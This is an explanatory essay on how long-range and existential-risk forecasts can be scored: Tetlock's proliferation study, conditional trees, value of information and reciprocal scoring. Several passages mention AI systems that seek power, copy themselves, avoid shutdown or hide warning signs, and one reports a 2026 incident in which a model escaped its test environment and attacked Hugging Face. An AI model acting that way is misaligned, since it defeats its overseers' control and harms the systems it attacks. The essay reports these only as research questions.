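People can change their minds about a danger without becoming more accurate. To find out who was right, researchers need forecasts written down as probabilities and kept until the outcome was known. Hardly any such records cover ten years or more. One comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who collected predictions about world politics in the 1980s and 1990s. Most looked no more than five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked a few dozen people about the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last came due in 2022.

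### About a minute per country

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each time they considered 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one. They estimated the probability that each would officially declare it had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. The researchers left out questions that anyone could have got right, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

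Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists in proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The 1988 specialists qualified by saying that much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, and the 1997 specialists by saying that they had written about the subject. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

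Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, which is partly why 65% of their answers were zero. Given these poor conditions, Tetlock and colleagues find it surprising that the exercise produced anything worth reporting.

Three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997, and India only in 1988, so these countries account for five of the 42 cases (12%). Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases (23%), including those of Sudan, Ethiopia and Ukraine.

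| Average Brier penalty (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: always forecasting the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always forecasting the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

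The base-rate forecasts in the table use the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance, so they are hard to beat. Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to a country going nuclear in the cases where it did, and 9% in the cases where it did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also did not simply exaggerate the danger they studied. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

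Specialists' forecasts about proliferation were almost as accurate over 25 years as over five. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to three commentators, Tetlock's team calculated how often forecasters had given a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 50%. The specialists scored 98% over five years and 97% over 25, while the generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

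### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

The political scientist Paul Poast suggests a technical explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023). Poast argues that people who only read the news overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon, whereas border disputes require less technical knowledge. The average forecasts for individual countries support only part of this. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to Taiwan, Japan and Saudi Arabia, none of which built a bomb. But they gave lower probabilities to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which a belief that bombs were easy to make would not explain. The specialists seem to have known which governments wanted a weapon badly enough to build one. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five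 to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later.

Borders may also be harder to predict for everyone, because they change for many different reasons. A specialist in Canadian separatism may know little about the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

This is good evidence that someone can forecast a slow political process 25 years ahead, but it is weaker than the statistics suggest. The main test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate pieces of evidence, but they are related. The five-year period is part of the 25-year period, all the positive cases come from three countries, and Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests. The results also depend on only 15 specialists.

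The specialists still beat the generalists when the comparison covered only the three countries that went nuclear and Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which caused serious concern but did not get the bomb. This result is the better answer to a possible objection that the specialists did well only because they dismissed easy cases such as Sweden. Tetlock's team replies that the specialists also led when the comparison included only the three countries that went nuclear, but that comparison is unfair to the generalists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging people only on extreme events that happened rewards whoever gave the highest numbers, even if they gave high numbers to everything.

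### Would one different event have reversed the result?

History could have gone another way, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain events had turned out differently. In 2022 they asked colleagues to rate how plausible some alternatives were. The raters judged only a nuclear-armed Iran to be at least moderately plausible.

If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead would have risen from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had given that outcome an average 25-year probability of 52%, compared with the generalists' 46%. The researchers then imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists' lead fell only to 0.36. In their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues add that a chain reaction through the Arab world "and beyond" would quickly erase the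 lead, but they do not say how many countries it would take. For the border forecasts, they imagined Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan successfully seceding, one at a time, and specialists still had no significant advantage.

In 1997 participants also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. No one did in either period, so the specialists scored better on this question because their estimates were lower.

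| Average Brier penalty on nuclear war | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| If one had begun between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| If one had begun between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, whoever gives an event the lower probability must score worse if it happens. By the participants' own estimates, the chance of that reversal was between 11% and 18%. The specialists' better score is therefore poor evidence that they understood the risk of nuclear war better, though this doesn't weaken their results on proliferation. Their record also gives little guidance about the rest of the century, because the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities for longer periods, 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100.

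### Older forecasts that are hard to score

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could trust the forecasts behind its grants, so Luke Muehlhauser looked for other records of long-range forecasts on its behalf. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that little can be learned from most past forecasting exercises.

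Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available later disagreed, and one counted only those aged 15 and over.

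Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few exercises included a simple forecasting method for comparison, so a high success rate might just mean that the questions were easy.

Studies that scored long-term forecasts reached very different results. Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise several in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. In one, only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead came true near the predicted date, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter-term ones. In another, about 80% of predictions made in 1967 about computing and communications in 2000 were right, but fewer than half of those about other fields were. A third found that 13 of 18 predictions about mental health care were right after 30 years, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 5% of the time.

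Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five authors who wrote in the 1990s, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, and overall accuracy was quite high. But Kott and Perconti had removed the authors' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". They also counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, even if no army used it. These choices made the predictions possible to score, but the results cannot show whether the authors were overconfident or underconfident.

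How researchers interpret a forecast can determine how accurate it appears. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts. The study treated each forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that space communication stations would have in 1985. The study counted this as a 13-year error because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

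Open Philanthropy's forecasts avoid some of these problems because staff often attach probabilities to them. By March 2022 it had scored 743 of its 2,850 predictions and found no clear relationship between their accuracy and their time horizon. However, staff choose what to predict, and they may make distant forecasts only when they expect little to change. Another 602 predictions were ready for scoring but still lacked a result, and these may differ from the scored ones.

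### How little a quiet record shows

Tetlock and colleagues chose kinds of change that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over long periods. They also had many countries to observe, whereas there is only one humanity, and many estimates of the risk to it are far lower.

Suppose Carla thinks the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1% a year and Dev thinks it is 1%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is:

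1 − (1 − annual risk)ⁿ

Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, Carla's estimate adds up to about 7% and Dev's to 52%, a difference that would matter enormously to any government. Yet 25 years without a catastrophe would hardly help to decide between them. Such a period has a 97.5% chance if Carla is right and a 77.8% chance if Dev is right. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio in Carla's favour, which for *n* years is:

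(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if Carla is right | Chance if Dev is right | Odds in Carla's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | 77.8% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | 71.8% | 3.6% | 20 to 1 |

After 25 quiet years, someone who first thought Carla and Dev were equally likely to be right would give Carla a 56% chance. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in Carla's favor would take about 330 quiet years, and the annual risk would have to stay the same. A constant risk is hardly plausible for AI or engineered pathogens, since the technology changes every year.

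The difference between Carla and Dev looks tiny on the Brier score. If they forecast one year at a time, each quiet year adds a penalty of 0.000001 for Carla and 0.0001 for Dev. The gap between specialists and generalists on 25-year proliferation questions was about 300 times larger than this yearly gap. A catastrophe would add a penalty of 0.998 for Carla and 0.980 for Dev, enough to cancel the lead Carla had built up over about 180 quiet years. A single question about the whole 25 years makes the gap look bigger, with penalties of 0.0006 for Carla and 0.049 for Dev if nothing happens. But the evidence is the same, and it still favors Carla by odds of only 1.25 to 1.

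Even the logarithmic score, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends for such small probabilities, cannot solve this problem. After 25 quiet years, Carla's total logarithmic score would be about 0.23 higher than Dev's, which is the logarithm of about 1.25. The score reflects the evidence accurately, but 25 quiet years provide very little evidence. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

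The answer scale used in 1988 and 1997 would not have shown the disagreement between Carla and Dev. Over five years, Carla's estimate comes to 0.5% and Dev's to 4.9%. Both would have answered zero, because Tetlock had told participants to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero.

Forecasts of how bad a disaster will be are harder still to test. Two people might agree about ordinary epidemics but disagree about how likely one is to kill billions. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a proof that proper scoring rules cannot reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only in the tail, meaning the most extreme outcomes. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to an earlier paper by Tetlock and others, argues that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods statisticians use to assess extreme risks, and that the probability of an extreme event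 is a poor guide to the expected damage. For example, a question about whether a disaster will kill more than 10% of humanity has the same answer whether 900 million people die or 8 billion. This is a fair criticism of relying on one threshold, though the XPT included questions about both catastrophe and extinction, which give some idea of the tail.

### Linked questions and distant rewards

Asking many questions helps only if their results are largely independent. If the scores on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as noisy as the average of two independent scores. The proliferation study had this problem, since India's nuclear tests prompted Pakistan's. The problem is probably worse for existential risk, because the answers to many questions about AI depend on the same few things, such as how quickly the technology advances.

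Rewards for accuracy also lose value the longer forecasters must wait for them. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 25 years is worth about $30 today, and one of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3. Most of today's forecasters will not live to collect the latter. But weak rewards do not rule out skill. Tetlock's participants answered quickly and anonymously, and the proliferation specialists still did well. They could draw on professional knowledge built up for other reasons. Forecasters of human extinction have no comparable cases to learn from, which may matter more than the size of the reward. Researchers have therefore looked for substitute measures that they can score sooner, such as how well people predict one another's forecasts.

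### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning can turn out wrong because it led people to act. The specialists' 52% forecast for Iran may have been too high, or it may have been about right and sanctions and military threats from governments with the same worry may have stopped Iran. The forecast itself probably did not change the outcome, because anonymous answers to an academic study are unlikely to have influenced those governments. People who issue public warnings about AI or pandemics, by contrast, usually want to change the outcome.

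A forecaster can allow for the effect of her own warning. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance if nobody acts, and her warning will halve that chance. An honest forecaster who expects the warning to work should say 5%. Her score will then be fair, but it won't include any credit for making the world safer. Reactions to a danger can also make it worse. Tetlock and colleagues note that if nuclear deterrence is fragile, governments may respond by supporting disarmament or by speeding up their own nuclear programmes.

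Another option is to forecast 10% "if nobody acts", but that forecast can't be scored if somebody does. Poast's example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that major war would return to Europe. He assumed that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate, but it would be fairer to call it untested, because nobody knows what would have happened without NATO.

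### Nobody scores an extinction

All these difficulties affect the proliferation study to some extent, but one is peculiar to extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Suppose the true probability of extinction is *q* and a forecaster states *p*. Someone can score the forecast only if humanity survives, which has a probability of 1 − *q*, and the Brier penalty will then be *p*². The forecaster's expected penalty is:

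(1 − *q*) × *p*²

This is smallest when *p* is zero, however large the true risk may be. A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of elections therefore rewards everyone for calling extinction impossible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes the general problem that a proper scoring rule stops being proper if some outcomes count for more than others. Here, extinction does not count at all. The public makes the opposite mistake when it reviews forecasts only after a disaster, because the forecasters who do best are then those who predicted disaster with certainty.

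The missing observer also complicates the evidence from past survival. Survival seems to be some evidence about the risk, though some would argue that it isn't, because people can only ever find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. A prisoner who lives through a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the guns were empty, even though she could not have observed her own death. But even if survival counts fully as evidence, 25 years of it favours Carla over Dev by only 1.25 to 1.

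A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave billions of people who could check the forecasts, if they still had the records and the will to do so. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore largely avoid the problem that no one would be left to check a forecast of extinction, but they still take a long time to test.

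## Two ways to judge a forecast before its outcome is known

No one can score a forecast about 2100 today, but researchers can identify events in the next few years that should change it, and then watch for them. They can also pay forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, which gives people a reason to work carefully even when no outcome is available.

### How experts build a conditional tree

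In forecasting, a "crux" is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a distant risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find good cruxes about AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events. Its branches show how likely each event is and how the distant risk would change if it did or did not happen.

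Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events before 2030 that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee picked one and estimated the risk again, assuming it had happened. They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. People who expected very fast progress in AI chose earlier dates. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

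Many of the ideas, such as the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", were too vague to score. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One question, about "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

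Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and did not claim that the group represented the field. The questions therefore mostly reflect what worried people would treat as warning signs.

### Value of information

A question is worth asking if its answer could change a forecaster's estimate and she does not already know what the answer will be. Value of information combines the two. Write *r* for her current estimate of the risk, *c* for the chance she gives the crux, *r₁* for her estimate if the crux happens and *r₀* for her estimate if it does not. Then:

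value of information = *c* × KL(*r₁*, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*r₀*, *r*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*))

This is how much her expected logarithmic score improves if she moves from *b* to *a* and *a* is correct. Value of information is therefore the improvement she expects from learning the answer to the crux.

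Suppose Elena puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She gives a crux a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate to 13% if it happened and lower it to 3% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. The value of information is:

0.2 × 0.04768 + 0.8 × 0.00488 = 0.0134

To interpret that figure, we compare it with the value of the most Elena could learn, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, that value is −*r* ln *r* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*) = 0.1985, with *r* = 0.05. The crux is worth 6.8% of this maximum, and McCaslin and colleagues report their results as percentages of this kind. If Elena gave the crux only a 1% chance but would still raise her forecast to 13% if it happened, it would be worth about 0.2% of the maximum.

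Even a serious event can have no value as a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the data from the 2023 debate, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her 3% estimate of the risk from AI would stay the same if this happened, so the question's value of information for her was zero.

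People find conditional forecasts hard. If Elena puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance of her crux happening at 20%, she cannot consistently put the risk given the crux above 25%, because 20% of 25% is already 5%. Superforecasters often broke this rule at first, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise their answers.

### How the questions compared with those on forecasting platforms

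Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the 2023 debate, spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, then around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, websites where the public makes forecasts. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. For events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later events they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

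The table shows some of the scores, including those from a separate group of 11 worried experts, who each answered only a few questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, housing or work (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
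| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap (by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: AI passes a version of the Turing test (by 2030) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Platform question: AI matches human intelligence (by 2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

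The comparison was uneven. Most of the interview questions had already passed a test of how informative they were, partly with the same eight superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Several of the platform questions were about subjects such as chess, films and robot football, and nobody had written them as signs of extinction. The result shows that people who look for informative questions can find better ones than the popular ones, but not that an hour-long interview and a tree are the best way to find them.

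One superforecaster also had a large effect on the scores. This person gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. Without it, the average for the interview questions up to 2030 would have been about a third lower, though still well above the platform average. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant in either group, so the exact order of the questions means little.

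The highest-scoring question for superforecasters is also of limited use as an early warning, because by the time AI had killed a million people, the danger would already be obvious to most people. The worried experts' questions about 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, while those about 2030 scored 0.6%. These experts most wanted to know whether anyone would manage to align very capable systems, and they did not expect to learn much about that in the next few years.

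Cruxes can also be ambiguous because an event may both reveal a danger and change it. The worried experts would raise their estimates if developers had to shut down a power-seeking system, and lower them if this had not happened by 2050. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such a scare might push governments and companies to act and reduce the risk. The reader also noted that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding such a warning. The experts' answers give only the net effect, so they do not show how much political reaction each expert assumed.

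### What would narrow a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. The researchers first measure the present disagreement by asking how much each person would gain from adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

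They then compare this with the disagreement the two people would have once they knew the answer:

value of discrimination = *D* now − [*c* × *D* if the crux happens + (1 − *c*) × *D* if it does not]

The two people may disagree about *c*, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

Suppose Farid puts the risk at about 1%. He gives Elena's crux a 2% chance, and would raise his estimate to 10% if it happened and lower it to 0.8% if it did not. Elena's odds on the crux are 1 to 4 and Farid's are 1 to 49, so the compromise is 1 to 14, or 6.7%. Their disagreement is currently 0.066. It would fall to 0.009 if the crux happened, because both would then be alarmed, and to about 0.029 if it did not, because Elena would be less worried. The expected disagreement is 0.028, so learning whether the crux happens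 should remove nearly 60% of their disagreement.

This works because Elena and Farid disagree about whether the crux will happen. Suppose Farid also gave it a 20% chance, and his risk estimate would be 4% if it happened and 0.25% if it did not. His overall estimate would still be 1%, but the expected disagreement would now rise by almost a fifth. If two consistent forecasters agree about the chance of a crux, this measure can never show an expected narrowing. Each person's present estimate is then an average of their two possible later estimates, with the same weights for both people, so their present disagreement cannot be larger than their expected later disagreement. To bring two sides together, researchers therefore need events that one side expects and the other does not.

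The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts produced few such events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and that one of the best cruxes for 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%. Individuals expected to learn more. At least half the people in each group had a question whose answer they expected to be at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which is similar to Elena's crux.

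But the two groups would mostly have learned from different questions. The worried group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

Both the sceptics and the worried group cared whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take a real demonstration of such behaviour seriously, and the worried group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding, so either result could narrow the gap between them.

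Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities were weak cruxes, although they take up much of the public discussion. This fits with both groups' belief that AI would probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100. A productivity boom would support that belief, but it would not show whether such systems would turn against people or whether people could control them.

Several weak cruxes together might have more effect than one, but their effects don't simply add up. Evaluators are more likely to find power-seeking AI in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI systems, so learning both is worth less than the sum of learning each. The 2023 study did not cover how the questions were related. The wording of the criteria may also matter. A reader of another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one criterion was much harder to meet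 than those listed beside it, because meeting it for a leading model that needs special hardware would take a team of human engineers.

### Have any of the warning signs appeared?

Most of the 2023 cruxes have until 2030 to happen, so we can conclude little from their not having happened yet. But a dramatic event can meet a crux early, and the incidents of 2026 came close to meeting at least one from the interviews. That crux is whether developers will have to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million after it seeks power, with hacking and spreading itself among the listed examples. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face was certainly hacking. Whether the incident counts depends on what the system cost and whether OpenAI tried to disable the model itself or only stopped one run. The eight superforecasters had said that an event meeting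 this crux would, on average, multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 2.4.

Seven of those superforecasters gave new estimates after the debate, though well before these incidents. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%, another raised theirs from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five did not change theirs. Both increases were about fourfold, much larger than the typical change during the debate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise that accompanied the new estimates, might explain the increases.

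In that exercise, the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four cruxes: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths caused by AI, and a power-seeking system. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Imagining four disasters in detail may make extinction easier to picture, so the two increases are weak evidence that the news had changed anyone's mind.

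A better test would compare how much people change their forecasts after a crux is settled with how much they had said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this as their questions resolve, starting in 2030, and forecasts about AI-assisted biological risk have already allowed a similar comparison. If people do update as they said they would, that will show that they can predict their own updates, but not that they were right to treat the crux as evidence about 2100.

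### Paying people to predict one another

Cruxes still depend on people's own accounts of what would persuade them. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward good forecasts on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer. They would choose forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster would earn more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

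The hope is that the easiest way to predict a careful group's answer is to study the question as they will, but other outcomes are also stable. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any work. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer.

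Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy outcomes by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the work and that the others know it. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, each forecaster does best by working hard and reporting what they find. The second assumption is reasonable for many questions but doubtful for existential risk, where people have studied the same arguments for months and their forecasts still differ by a factor of 100 or more.

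A slightly more general model shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose a forecaster gives some weight, *α*, to being right and some weight, *π*, to the prize for matching others, and both penalties grow with the square of the error. Her best forecast is:

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the forecast she expects from others) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

If a forecaster has no reason to think others will differ from her, her own estimate is the same as the one she expects from them, and she reports her true belief. If she believes 5% but expects the others to say 1%, and gives equal weight to stating her belief and matching theirs, she will report 3%. A larger prize would make her work harder, but would also pull her answer closer to 1%.

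### Two experiments during the pandemic

Karger and colleagues tested the incentives in June 2021 by asking online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The final sample was 1,284 people. The researchers told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In a second group, the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in a control group they would be awarded by lottery.

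The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower numbers are better, and the median time people spent.

| Group | Error in best guess | Error across the full range of forecasts | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

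People scored on how well they predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were almost as accurate as people scored against the outcomes. The difference between the two groups' best guesses was not statistically significant. When the researchers included the high and low ends of people's forecasts, the group scored against outcomes did somewhat better, and this difference was statistically significant. Both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group, so expecting either kind of score improved accuracy.

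This is good evidence that people will work to predict an expert panel, but the panel's members were competing for prizes that depended on the real outcomes, which no panel on extinction can do. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as much closer to proxy scoring, which judges a forecast against a trusted substitute for the outcome, than to reciprocal scoring, in which the panel would also be trying to predict someone else. The experiment did not test whether people predicting one another stay close to the truth.

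The other experiment used such a circle. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, including deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers told them to imagine that the government adopted each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Without this instruction, a forecaster might treat a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic had got worse, and so predict more deaths with it than without it.

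The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, over 40,000, and ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later studies supported some of these judgements, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. Those studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, the order in the question was stricter than most that American states had used.

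Agreement between the teams did not prevent a large error in the forecasts that could be checked. Assuming no change of policy, the combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020, which was within the range the forecasters had thought plausible. By late September 2021, it had already reported almost 317,000 for that year, almost three times the full-year forecast. Two independent teams can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring would then reward both of them for it.

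### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods that use people's predictions of one another when there is no outcome to check. One of the best known is Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer to a question and also predict how many others will choose each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions, but it also gives a bonus for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

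bonus = ln(actual share who chose the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 30% of respondents say that the risk of extinction from AI is above 5%, but the group had expected only 20% to say so. Each of them scores ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41. Those who put the risk at 5% or below each score ln(70 ÷ 80), or −0.13. The minority gets the bonus because its answer was more common than the group expected.

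This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Each respondent can therefore expect her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

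Reciprocal scoring is simpler than Bayesian truth serum because each person gives only one forecast, and the reward depends only on how far it is from the other group's median. But it never rewards someone for holding a view that turns out to be surprisingly common, and an unpopular forecast earns less money.

### Who predicted the others best in 2022

The 2022 tournament recorded people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so researchers could compare the two. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the estimates of the fifth of each group who best predicted others' forecasts and the fifth who predicted them worst.

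| Skill at predicting others | Superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

The paper suggests that the people who best understood others' views, and so probably their arguments, saw less danger. This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts.

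However, this link could also arise if people use their own opinions to guess other people's, because anyone far from the median would then guess badly. Most probabilities of extinction were close to zero, so a forecast could be many more percentage points above the median than below it. If the median is 1%, someone at 0.01% who assumes that everyone agrees with her is wrong by about one percentage point, while someone at 30% who assumes the same is wrong by 29. Measured as a ratio, the person at 0.01% is further off, by a factor of 100 compared with 30. Measuring errors in percentage points would therefore make worried people look worse at predicting others' opinions, even if both sides relied on their own opinions equally.

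The comparison also cannot show which estimate of the risk is correct. Even if the worried minority were right, the best predictor of the group's answers would still be someone who expected most people to give low numbers. The result is a reason to doubt that the most worried participants understood the others well, but only a weak reason to prefer the lower estimates.

### Does reciprocal scoring reward conformity?

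Karger and colleagues accept that a forecaster may misreport her belief if she expects the other group to be biased. They reply that she has little reason to expect bias from superforecasters, who have excellent records and have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same case in terms of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

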